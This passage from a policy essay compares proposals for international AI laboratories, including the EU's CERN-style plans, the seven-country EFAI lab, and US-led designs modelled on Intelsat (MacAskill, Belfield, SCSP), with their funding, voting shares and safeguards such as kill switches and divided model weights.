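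But enforcement also requires research. An inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would need to know which tests reliably identify a dangerous model. Stronger laws would also make a laboratory more useful. Chatham House gives the example of the aerospace industry, where companies must share information to meet safety requirements. A similar duty on AI developers would give a laboratory access to information without relying on their goodwill, at least in the countries that imposed it. The objection is a good reason not to offer a laboratory in place of regulation, but a weak reason not to build one.

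### What a laboratory would add to the national institutes

Governments already have a looser arrangement than a joint laboratory. After the first AI safety summits, Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada each created a national institute. According to Chatham House, these institutes have signed bilateral cooperation agreements and aim to form an international network. Their funding is uneven, and NDTV Profit calls the British institute the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models.

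The British results show how much one country can do alone, without a treaty. The institute found that models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 9% to about 50% between 2023 and 2025, and in 2025 it recorded the first time a model completed an expert-level task. A joint laboratory that only repeated such tests would add little for Britain.

A joint laboratory would be more useful to countries that have researchers but too little compute to study large models. Companies might also prefer to negotiate with one secure laboratory than with a growing number of national institutes, each with staff who could leak a model. The laboratory could take on the longer research Ho and colleagues have in mind on how to make models reliable, while the national institutes continued to test new releases.

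The institutes could start small, as CERN's planners did, by pooling some staff and computing time to study older models, which would not require the companies' newest weights. Extending the work to unreleased models would require the US government's agreement. Britain intends to make common standards for frontier AI the main focus of its G20 presidency, LBC reports, but Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence".

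## A laboratory run by Europe or a coalition of middle powers

A laboratory that builds its own models would not have to ask American companies or the White House for access to American models. Of the proposals for such a laboratory, the European plan has come closest to getting government funding. In her political guidelines for 2024–2029, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council that would "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". The Centre for Future Generations published a report in 2024 on what such a body would need and a blueprint in 2025 for how to run it.

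### The Centre for Future Generations' design

The Centre's 2024 report puts the cost of the first three years at €31.5 billion, within a range of €30–35 billion. The largest item is €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips. Buildings and cooling would cost €6.5 billion, the equipment that links the chips €5 billion, staff €4.5 billion, energy €1.5 billion and other operations €1 billion. The staff budget assumes 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year, far above civil-service pay.

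The researchers would work in a single talent hub, in a city with good transport and many AI specialists. The computers would be in one to five compute hubs, wherever there was enough land and steady clean power. The Centre says that giving every member state a share of the chips, as governments would be tempted to do, would be unacceptably inefficient. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange data, and long distances between them slow the work down. If there were five compute hubs, each would have 40,000 superchips, which the Centre estimated was enough to train a model as large as those the leading companies were developing in 2024.

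The Centre proposes three to ten research programmes on approaches that companies neglect, such as systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour. It does not want the laboratory to compete with American companies by using their method, because those companies have more experience, better infrastructure and years of unpublished improvements to their algorithms. The laboratory would still train large general-purpose models, partly for revenue and partly to learn how to run big projects.

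The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* (2025) takes its management model from ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. A programme director would defend a plan during a three-month trial and then have five to seven years to carry it out, with wide freedom to hire people and award grants. Universities and companies across Europe would do the open research, while in-house teams would handle sensitive work. Countries that did not host the central facility could therefore also receive some of the money. At least a quarter of spending on compute and staff would go to foundational research, which the Centre fears would otherwise lose out to projects with quicker results.

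A board of national representatives would control strategy and leave daily decisions to management. Two independent expert boards would advise it. The Mission Alignment Board would check that the work still served the laboratory's founding purpose, and the Scaling and Deployment Board would help write and enforce the safety rules for training and releasing larger models. Companies could advise but would not vote.

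The founders would include the EU, its close partners in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive work. Partial members would pay less and take part only in lower-security projects. The board could suspend a member's voting rights, restrict its access or expel it if, for example, it passed technology to an outsider.

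The Centre would use RAND's five-level security scale. Open research would need level 1 or 2, and sensitive work level 3 or 4. A level 4 system can probably withstand most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies, but only level 5 is meant to stop their top-priority operations. The Centre would move to level 5 later, as its models became more valuable. Waiting is risky because an agency that expected the laboratory to succeed could break in before the upgrade.

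### Why the Centre chose a Joint Undertaking

The Centre asked The Good Lobby, a civic advocacy organisation, to compare the legal forms of six existing institutions, including CERN, the European Research Council and EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers. The Good Lobby recommended the Joint Undertaking, the form EuroHPC uses. A Joint Undertaking is a separate legal body for research partnerships between the EU, governments and companies, which the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

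Speed was one of the main reasons for favouring a Joint Undertaking. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking was operating ten months after its formal proposal, whereas CERN's treaty came into force almost five years after the first public speech proposing the laboratory. A Joint Undertaking can also accept private money, sell products, set its own salaries and admit countries outside the EU. The European Research Council cannot act as a legal entity in its own right or do joint research with companies, so it would not suit a laboratory meant to do both.

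EuroHPC also shows the limits of this form. The EU's auditors found that EuroHPC had only 36 staff in 2023 and had missed its recruitment target, partly because it struggled to find specialists. The Centre points out that EuroHPC chose its restrictive hiring rules voluntarily, so a new body could write better ones. This is legally possible, but many of the same governments would write the new rules and might choose similar restrictions.

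A Joint Undertaking would not solve the funding problem either. Horizon Europe, the EU's entire research programme, has about €95 billion for seven years, and the laboratory would need a third of that in three years. The Centre thinks it unrealistic to find that much in the existing EU budget. It suggests that member states borrow jointly, as they did during the pandemic, or that the Commission, national governments and companies pool their money. AI chips, the largest expense, last about four years on average, so the laboratory would soon have to pay for new ones.

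### What the Commission has funded

The Commission first applied the CERN label to data centres. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to direct €200 billion into European AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. She called this public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI", according to Evertiq's *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development* (2025). That May, RCR Wireless' *Inside InvestAI* (2025) still listed the research council she had promised among the Commission's future initiatives.

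The €200 billion included much less new public money than the headline suggested. *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (Warso, 2026) explains that private investors had conditionally pledged €150 billion of it over five years. The Commission cannot create new budgets on its own, so it assembled the other €50 billion largely from programmes the EU had already approved.

The Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026. It offers up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and hopes to attract another €20 billion from investors, according to WPXI's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. Under the terms reported in ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, four smaller projects could each receive up to €500 million from the EU over two phases, and three larger ones up to €1 billion each, which the countries taking part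 must match. The first phase accounts for at most €1 billion of the EU's share, and *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) also puts the committed funding at only about €1 billion. Bidding closed on 12 November. The Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027, and construction would start later that year, so the machines may not be running until 2028 or 2029.

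The Commission is also supporting one attempt to build a frontier model. In June 2026 a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, won its Frontier AI Grand Challenge. EUROPA is to build an openly available model with more than 400 billion parameters (another name for weights) that works in all 24 official EU languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). AI Central's *Sovereign Compute* describes the prize as up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for one year. That would be 800 of the roughly 32,000 AI chips EuroHPC had when the Centre counted them in 2024. The network has grown since, but EUROPA's share is still small for a project this ambitious.

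RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, has the name closest to von der Leyen's original promise. It helps scientists in every field use AI. In October 2026 the Commission asked companies and foundations to pledge models, computing time, data or training to it. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* lists Nvidia, Google DeepMind and the Novo Nordisk Foundation among the first to pledge. Under the scheme, CERN itself is working with Mistral, a French AI company, on a large model for physics.

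| Programme | Function | Money or compute | State of play in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gigafactories | Data centres for companies, universities and public bodies | Up to €10 billion public, €20 billion private hoped for | Bids closed; decisions due by early 2027 |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | One open model in 24 languages | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC for a year | EUROPA won in June |
| RAISE | AI tools and computing for scientists | EU research grants and donations in kind | First pledges made in October |
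| IPCEI-AI | Industrial AI projects in 19 countries | Over €10 billion | Launched in September |
| European Future AI Initiative | Non-profit research laboratory | Over €1 billion, partly in kind | Launched in December; opening due in spring 2027 |

The IPCEI-AI figures come from *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026). A laboratory could use less than the totals suggest, because most of this money pays for buildings, chips and company projects.

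### Is any of this a CERN?

Hoos and Irgens, who speak for the research confederation CAIRNE, accuse the Commission of taking a popular idea and changing its meaning. They attribute CERN's success to its treaty, its single site for people and equipment, its entirely public funding, and its council, to which each member sends one scientific and one political delegate. By contrast, the gigafactories are up to seven partnerships with private investors, and Hoos and Irgens consider the AI programme for science mostly a collection of research grants.

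The Commission argues that Europe needs computing power first. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, calls access to the "raw scale" of the gigafactories' computing power a "strategic necessity". Start-ups, universities and public authorities could use the gigafactories, which require no new treaty, and the Commission hopes that steady demand will encourage European firms to design AI processors.

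Hoos and Irgens are right that the CERN label doesn't fit, but a shared data centre still has value. If all seven gigafactories reach 100,000 chips each, they will have 700,000 in total, compared with the 400,000 the Centre asked for. But the gigafactories lack a permanent research staff with a common programme and priority access to the machines. They will rent time to many separate users, none of whom will be responsible for making general-purpose AI trustworthy.

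The Centre's design would also fail part of the CAIRNE test because it accepts private money and uses EU law instead of a separate treaty. Hoos and Irgens worry more about an institution that depends on the Commission and industry, while the Centre worries more about one that is set up too late.

### The seven-country laboratory

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is much closer to a joint laboratory. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched it in Paris on 2 December 2026, with the Commission's support. Its laboratory should begin work in the second quarter of 2027.

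Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that the governments are preparing a European digital infrastructure consortium, a type of EU body that lets several states run a shared digital project. The consortium will pool its members' computing time and own the laboratory, a non-profit European company. The laboratory will recruit researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. Other countries can join the consortium. An earlier consortium of this type, in which 16 states train language models, had less than €100 million to spend, which the Centre judged far too little for competitive models.

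EFAI has more money, but not on the scale the Centre wanted. The French presidency values the first phase at over €1 billion. Of this, €800 million over five years comes from private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. Their contribution combines cash, computing time and engineering help, but the announcement did not give the amount of cash.

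The seven governments are also considering whether to contribute 100 million hours of chip time a year for five years, which equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. Finland's LUMI supercomputer, part of the EuroHPC network, already has 11,912. The laboratory could run serious experiments with that much compute, but the Centre's design has about 35 times as many chips. Researchers would also need many of the chips in one place at the same time, and the governments have not named the sites.

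The planned research suits these limits. EFAI plans to look beyond today's chatbots and study models that predict how physical scenes change, new methods of learning, and tools for scientific discovery. In Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, said the next breakthroughs should be made in Europe as well as used there. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a laboratory for frontier models that will reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. With the resources announced so far, EFAI is more likely to achieve Standerski's aim than to reduce that reliance.

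### Why middle powers might pool their resources

Britain, Switzerland and Canada are not among the seven, although the Centre saw them as natural founders. They share Europe's main difficulty of training good researchers but lacking the computing power to keep them. The Centre's 2024 report says Europe produced 12% of top-tier AI undergraduates and the United States 18%. Only 71% of AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe still worked there, and more than 13% had left for the United States.

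The gap in computing power is far wider. In 2024 the Centre counted 32,000 AI chips in EuroHPC's supercomputers, most of them older or lower-quality models. Microsoft alone was reportedly aiming for the equivalent of 1.8 million by the end of that year. That is 56 times as many, and the Centre put the difference in computing power at roughly 100 times because Microsoft's chips were better. This comparison leaves out Europe's private data centres, but private computing in Europe is largely controlled by foreign companies. A Commission report from June 2026 listed the EU's five leading cloud providers, all of them American. According to WPXI, the seven gigafactories would more than double the capacity of the EU's present network of AI data centres, but that would be a modest gain against a gap of this size.

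Advocates of a commercial version call it an "Airbus for AI". France and West Germany founded Airbus in 1970 because no European planemaker could compete alone with the American manufacturers. Governments lent it money to develop aircraft, and factories in several countries shared the work. Airbus is a better precedent than CERN for anyone who wants Europe to sell AI, because it entered a market that American companies already dominated.

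Airbus took until 2003 to deliver more airliners than Boeing in a year. It could take that long to catch up because airlines buy the same type of aircraft for decades, so a late design can still earn back its cost. A frontier model may have only months before a better one replaces it. Dividing the work among member countries would also be awkward. Airbus could build wings in one country and fuselages in another, but a large training run works best when the chips are close together.

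Companies may also combine without waiting for governments. In April 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere bought Germany's Aleph Alpha, forming a multinational company from two middle powers without a treaty. But as AI Central points out, the takeover raised doubts about whether Aleph Alpha would keep its promises on European sovereignty. An Airbus-style company with government shareholders could give firmer guarantees.

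### The stag hunt

Each middle power would gain from a large laboratory only if enough others joined. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. For a government, the hare might be a contract with an American company or a subsidy for a domestic one.

Suppose the laboratory is worth *b* to each member if enough countries join and nothing if they do not. Each member pays *c* either way, and a country that stays out gets *h* from its best alternative. A government that puts the chance of enough others joining at *p* can expect *pb − c* from joining, so it should join only if *p* is greater than *(h + c)/b*. If *b* is 6, *c* is 2 and *h* is 1, this threshold is one half. There are two stable outcomes. All the countries join if they all expect the laboratory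 to succeed, and none join if they all expect it to fail, even though all would be better off with it.

CERN's convention bound no state until enough states had ratified it. A similar clause would remove most of the risk that a country pays for a laboratory that never reaches a useful size. The EU could also contribute a large sum first, so that fewer national contributions were needed. EFAI's seven governments have reduced the risk by planning something small enough to start without other countries.

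But the stag hunt assumes that countries outside the laboratory get nothing from it. If the laboratory publishes all its results, a government can use them for free without joining, so it may refuse to pay even when it is sure that the others will join. The Centre's design limits this temptation by keeping sensitive work for full members and by licensing the most capable models where publishing them would be too dangerous. EFAI has promised open science, which will help it recruit academics, but it has not yet decided on the licences for its models, which will affect how much a government gains by joining.

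### The suspension of June 2026

Britain's dispute over early testing followed a broader cut-off in June 2026, when foreign nationals lost access to Anthropic's latest models. European officials had warned for years about relying on foreign technology, but in this case nationality alone decided who could use the most advanced AI. A European company could not have kept its access by running the same models in a data centre at home.

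The suspension lowered *h* in the stag hunt, because an American contract is worth less if the American government can interrupt it. If *h* falls from 1 to 0 in the example above, a government should join when it sees at least a one-in-three chance of success, instead of one in two. The laboratory also becomes more valuable, because its models would still be available during the next suspension.

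European leaders now make this argument openly. Von der Leyen told the Paris conference in December that "over the past year, we have seen the United States and China restrict access," and she called for investment where dependence was most dangerous (Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026)). A week earlier, the EU had announced plans for a €50 billion investment in AI and quantum computing (CNA's *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026)).

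The suspension's effect on what governments paid for is harder to show. The gigafactories date from February 2025, and the Commission opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge four months before the suspension. EFAI came afterwards, but its first projects would not replace the models that foreigners had lost access to. Britain had its own dispute with Washington in September and got its early access back within weeks. If access returns each time, governments may decide to tolerate occasional interruptions.

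A European laboratory would still depend on America. Stan notes that the gigafactories' chips will still be American, and AMD is a founding partner of EFAI. But depending on chips is safer than depending on a company's online service, because chips already installed in Europe would keep working, while a supplier can switch off a service in an afternoon. The Centre assumes a four-year lifespan, so a laboratory with new machines would have some time to find another supplier.

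### Would it always be behind?

The most common objection is that such a laboratory would spend billions and still trail the leading companies by several model generations. The Centre's own figures support this. In 2024 it chose 200,000 superchips because it thought that number would be competitive by 2026, but by late 2026 no government had ordered them for a joint laboratory. The Centre also cited reports that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a single site with millions of chips for 2028–2030, about when the first gigafactories could open with perhaps 100,000 each. Microsoft was spending $19 billion a quarter on data centres in 2024, a rate that would use up the laboratory's whole three-year budget in about six months.

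The Centre for Future Generations warned in 2024 that the EU might have its last chance to catch up in AI, because catching up would become more expensive the longer it waited. If that argument is right, the EU's chances are worse two years later.

The Centre answers that Europe can lead in trustworthiness without leading in ability. It cites a RAND analysis which found that the top companies invest far more in making models capable than in making them safe, so a public laboratory could overtake them in safety research quite quickly. This is plausible for research, because the laboratory could use a year-old model to develop, for example, a better way to detect false reasoning, which could be useful on anyone's models.

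It is less plausible for products. The Centre argues elsewhere that the AI market is close to winner-takes-most and that inferior models may have hardly any users. A hospital might accept a slightly weaker model that made fewer dangerous mistakes, but probably not one several generations old. Also, if the laboratory bets on neglected methods and publishes one that works, American companies can copy it and train a larger model with it sooner than the laboratory can.

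A laboratory could also improve its members' bargaining position, because a government with an acceptable substitute can refuse bad terms from an American supplier. The substitute only has to be good enough for the work that would otherwise stop. This favours a laboratory that concentrates on a few essential uses, such as defending computer networks or running public services. The countries might have other ways to put pressure on Washington, but a laboratory would at least reduce the harm that losing access to American models could do to them.

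Secure access requires the least from the laboratory. A country can download an open-weight model and run it on its own chips, and then no foreign company or government can withdraw it. The Centre accepts that if open models keep up with the frontier, it makes less sense for the laboratory to train its own from scratch. In that case, the laboratory should adapt open models and study their faults. This would be much cheaper than racing OpenAI, but it relies on other developers continuing to release their best models. If they stopped, the laboratory would need enough staff and compute to continue developing the last model they released.

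The Centre says that if the research fails altogether, the laboratory could rent its chips to companies and universities, which badly needed them in 2024. That would recover part of the money, provided the chips were still new enough to be in demand.

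## A US-led laboratory on the model of Intelsat

A European laboratory would make its members less dependent on American companies but would probably lag behind those companies. Another approach is to build a laboratory led by the United States, give it most of the votes, and ask it to accept some limits in return. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, models his proposal on Intelsat, the consortium that governments founded in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Satellites, like AI, had both commercial and strategic value, and the United States led the field.

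### How Intelsat worked

In 1961 the United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. That May, President Kennedy promised a global satellite system in the same speech that committed the country to a moon landing. His government wanted to win over developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and to forestall AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, whose planned system would probably have served only rich countries. The United States chose to share control of the system, though its allies put little pressure on it to do so, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a Forethought paper by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar.

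Congress created a private company, Comsat, in 1962. Telephone and other communications carriers held half its shares, the public held the rest, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Comsat held the American stake in Intelsat and managed the satellites for all the members, under a committee on which the members voted. It bought the satellites from other companies.

The founding agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1964 and took effect the same day for eleven countries, as Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) records. The full text is in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member paid a fixed percentage of the cost, which the negotiators estimated at $200 million, and received the same percentage of the ownership and the votes. The percentages followed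 expected telephone traffic, which included international calls and long domestic ones, such as those to Hawaii, so the United States started with about 60%. Countries that joined later could take no more than 17% combined, which kept the American share above half.

The committee tried to agree unanimously and usually did. Otherwise, a simple majority could decide routine business. For fourteen matters, including budgets, large contracts, launches and the type of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own vote by 12.5 percentage points. The United States held 60% of the votes, so it could block any proposal, but to pass one of these it needed allies with another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European member had to agree. For some of these decisions, the margin fell to 8.5 points after sixty days, which allowed the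 United States to go ahead with the support of those three countries alone.

Members could use inventions from jointly funded work without paying royalties. The agreement exempted launch technology from this rule, which could also be used in nuclear missiles. CERN's founders had likewise left out a reactor. A general-purpose AI model, however, has no sensitive part that its developers could leave out.

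### How the American share shrank

European governments accepted these terms because they were temporary. The 1964 agreement obliged the United States to convene a conference on permanent arrangements, and everyone expected the US technological lead to have narrowed by then. Talks began in February 1969. The members had hoped a new agreement would be in force by January 1970, but it took effect only in February 1973.

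The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) based each member's share on its actual use of the satellites and capped any governor's vote on the board at 40%. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held. With 40% of the votes, the United States could block a decision by the first route, but it needed at least three other governors to join it to block one by the second. Every state had one vote in a separate assembly. Comsat also lost the management of the system, after a transition that ended in 1979.

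Intelsat's route was faster than CERN's. The 1964 agreement came two years after the act that created Comsat, and the first satellite went up eight months later. The process was fast partly because few parties were negotiating, since the European governments bargained as a bloc, and partly because they put off the hardest questions. Comsat had also ordered the first satellite before the agreement existed.

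Whether allies should accept the same bargain for AI depends on whether the American lead would shrink or grow. In the 1960s, Europe's bargaining position improved with time. But if advanced AI speeds up AI research, whoever controls it first could pull further ahead, and the allies would have less to bargain with when the terms were renegotiated.

### MacAskill's design

MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) turns this model into a detailed plan, with a draft treaty in plain English. The project would build AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Many definitions set a lower bar.

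The laboratory would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share sensitive intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they are important to the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants to make it easier for China to join later. Any other country could buy in, as could large companies. France and Italy, which helped launch the European Future AI Initiative, would have to join this way.

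Members could not train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval. They would also have to accept oversight to check that the model was not learning to meaningfully automate AI research. The project could change the FLOP threshold as algorithms improved.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He thinks a large lead is worth it, because the developers could then stop at a dangerous moment without a rival overtaking them.

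Half the compute would be on American soil and half in other founding countries. The United States might still seize the data centres once AGI existed, so MacAskill adds two safeguards. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six out of nine).

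He suggests Shamir's secret sharing for this. The decryption key is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each founder holds one other point on the curve. If the curve is a random polynomial of degree five, any six points determine it and reveal the key, while five points are compatible with every possible key. The method protects stored copies well, but a data centre that is serving users needs the weights in a usable form, so a government that took over a running system might not need the other founders' pieces.

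MacAskill admits that the United States might refuse the kill switches. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a milder version, which it credits to Lukas Finnveden. Each founding country would own a share of the chips and could destroy only that share. Assuming each country's share matched its investment, the United States would keep most of the chips even if every ally destroyed its share.

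Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they had verifiably not attempted unauthorised training above the threshold and had not attacked members. Countries in good standing would receive a share of the profits, access to the models the project released, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Only members could buy the most advanced chips. The project would exclude non-members that were not in good standing from all AI-related trade.

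MacAskill has become more hesitant about the plan since he first wrote it, because he now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe.

### Who could outvote the United States?

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. States in good standing would receive 10%, and the remaining 23% would be sold in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have no vote. A simple majority would decide most questions, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the vote. These include choosing the developer, setting limits on the AI's behaviour, deploying a model and releasing its weights.

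The founders together hold 67%, just over the threshold. If they all agreed, they could carry any major decision, even if China bought the entire 23% on sale and every other country opposed them. If they disagreed, the result would depend heavily on who had bought those shares.

Suppose companies buy all the equity on sale, equity without a vote is not counted, and states in good standing can vote with their 10%. The United States then holds 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, and passes the two-thirds threshold alone. The same would be true on the first day, before anyone had bought a share. If countries buy *x* percentage points of the equity on sale, the American share of the vote is 52/(77 + *x*), which falls below two-thirds only when *x* is greater than 1.

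States in good standing might have no vote, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. The American share of the vote would then be 52/(67 + *x*), where *x* is the number of points other countries have bought, and the United States could act alone until *x* exceeded 11.

| Who buys the 23% | Can states in good standing vote? | Voting shares | US share of the vote |
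|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0% |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8% |
| Companies, or nobody yet | Yes | 77 | 67.5% |
| Companies, or nobody yet | No | 67 | 77.6% |

In MacAskill's summary of the plan, two-thirds of the founders must also approve each major decision, so the United States would need five allies. But the draft treaty doesn't include this rule, the kill switches or the divided weights. Amending the treaty counts as a major decision, so under the draft the United States, with 67.5% of the vote, could rewrite the rules by itself.

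This looks like a drafting gap, and it is easy to close. The treaty could include the founders' rule, or measure the two-thirds threshold against all equity, including non-voting equity. It could also use Intelsat's 1964 formula, which required a margin of votes beyond the largest member's own, so that member always needed allies, however large its share became.

Even a corrected treaty would let the United States make ordinary decisions alone, because it has a majority in every row of the table. Intelsat's budgets needed allied votes. MacAskill's proposal would not require them for budgets or for starting a training run, although every run would have to follow a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes.

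### A partnership without votes

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a different arrangement, a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, modelled it on the programme that developed the F-35 fighter aircraft. Lockheed Martin led that programme for the US government, and allied countries joined in three tiers. The tiers differed in how much a country paid, how much technology it received, whether its companies could bid for work, and how soon it got the aircraft.

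Belfield thinks formal votes would risk gridlock, or a defeat that the US government would never accept. He therefore expects the US to make decisions itself after notifying or consulting its partners. Allies could negotiate terms before joining, and could object or leave later. The computers would be in the United States, and its security agencies would protect them.

The partnership would start by training one frontier model as a pilot. Members would order the next generation of chips for it in advance, since other customers would already have bought the current one. If the pilot went well, they would pay for a larger machine, and then another, deciding every year or two whether to continue. Belfield would not ban outside development, and companies outside the partnership could still build smaller models. But chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually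 to nobody else. Companies would get those chips once the partnership had moved on to newer ones.

The gradual start is an advantage, because governments could stop after the pilot without having dismantled an industry. The allies' right to leave is a weaker protection, because by the time they had a serious complaint, their money would be in American data centres and the weights under American guard. MacAskill's kill switches address this problem but make his plan harder for Washington to accept.

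The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, would give votes to companies as well as states, but for a body that does not build anything. SCSP's *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)* describes a forum under the G20 that would agree on standards for national regulators to apply. States together would have twice as many votes as companies. Each state's votes would depend on how many large AI developers it had, with a minimum of one. If six of ten such developers were American, the US government would have about 40% of all votes, and its companies another 20% if companies' votes were equal. (This ignores the minimum votes for states without a large developer.)

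| | MacAskill | Belfield | SCSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Build AGI | Train frontier models | Agree on standards |
| Who decides | Votes follow equity | The US government, after consulting allies | States and companies, with two-thirds of votes for states |
| Outside development | Needs approval above 10^27 FLOP | Loses access to the newest chips | Continues |
| China | May buy equity | Stays out | Joins |

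SCSP rejected a treaty because the US Senate seldom ratifies treaties. The Intelsat model could partly avoid this problem, since the 1964 agreement took effect for the United States as soon as it was signed. But a president who signed a similar agreement on AI would probably still need Congress to stop American companies from training large models on their own.

### What would Washington gain?

MacAskill and Belfield both argue that allies would share the cost. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. If the founders paid in proportion to their equity, the United States would owe $520 billion and the other eight founders a combined $150 billion. In practice they would owe somewhat more, because states in good standing would not pay for their 10% of the equity. Sharing the cost would save money for a government that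 had already decided to build AGI itself. But private investors currently pay for American frontier models, so a government that joined would take on a cost it can now leave to them.

A joint project might also attract foreign researchers who would not help the United States build AGI only for itself, and Americans who distrust their own government. In 2026, however, the US administration put American control ahead of cooperation in both the June suspension of foreigners' access and the September dispute over British testing. Neither case concerned a joint laboratory.

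The argument about chips is stronger. The United States designs the leading AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML that it cannot replace. An agreement could give the project first claim on chips, raise production and keep advanced chips from rivals. This would suit an administration that wants to protect the US lead. But Washington might hope to get the same promises through separate deals, without giving other countries a vote.

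The ban on outside training would probably be the hardest term to accept. Its threshold is about 50 times the compute that Belfield estimates was used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. In 2024 he projected that frontier training runs would reach that threshold by about 2028. The ban would therefore restrict American companies' most valuable work and conflict with Trump's stated opposition to reining in AI.

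MacAskill replies that attitudes could change quickly. If American leaders thought AI was comparable to electricity or flight, they would care mainly about cost. If they expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, they would place far more value on control and on having time to proceed carefully. He thinks leaders are more likely to hold the first belief, but that a joint project is more likely if they hold the second. But leaders who expected an intelligence explosion might instead prefer a purely national project.

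### What allies could threaten

Allies might not have to wait for the United States to invite them. MacAskill suggests that a group of democracies first form a coalition and then bargain with the United States together, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. He lists threats the coalition could make and concedes that many seem unlikely today, but he expects governments to behave differently if they believe another country is about to build AGI and leave them powerless.

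The most damaging threat would be to withhold chips or chipmaking machines, but it would work slowly because the United States could keep using the chips it already had. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that the United States could stop depending on these supplies once it had built its own industry or bought enough chips to develop AGI. Taiwan, which manufactures the chips, is not among MacAskill's proposed founders. A coalition without Taiwan could stop the supply of new machines to TSMC but could not order TSMC to stop delivering chips.

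The allies would also risk their own security. Belfield notes that East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence against China, and he doubts that Britain or France could replace it. For the same reason, a threat to sell chips to China instead would frighten Japan and South Korea at least as much as Washington. MacAskill even mentions cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, but these are hard to imagine from governments that depend on American protection.

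Two other threats are less dangerous to make. Allies could forbid their citizens to work on American projects, although this would be hard to enforce against researchers already living in California. They could also close their markets to American AI, which would cost American companies revenue but leave the allies' own firms and public services with worse tools, at least until they had a substitute.

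US allies could also threaten to build a rival laboratory. Belfield imagines a project that combines Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He calls it a second-best option that might still persuade Washington to include its allies properly. In the 1960s European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, realised they lacked the technology, and took the best deal they could get. The European Future AI Initiative is still too small to put European governments in a much stronger position now.

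MacAskill replies that the threats need not be very credible, because the plan would require so little of the United States. The voting shares would require little, but the kill switches and the training ban would require much more. Britain regained early access to American models, which suggests that allies can win smaller concessions through ordinary diplomacy. But Washington can withdraw that access, whereas a vote would give allies a lasting right to refuse deployment.

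### Bureaucracy and concentrated power

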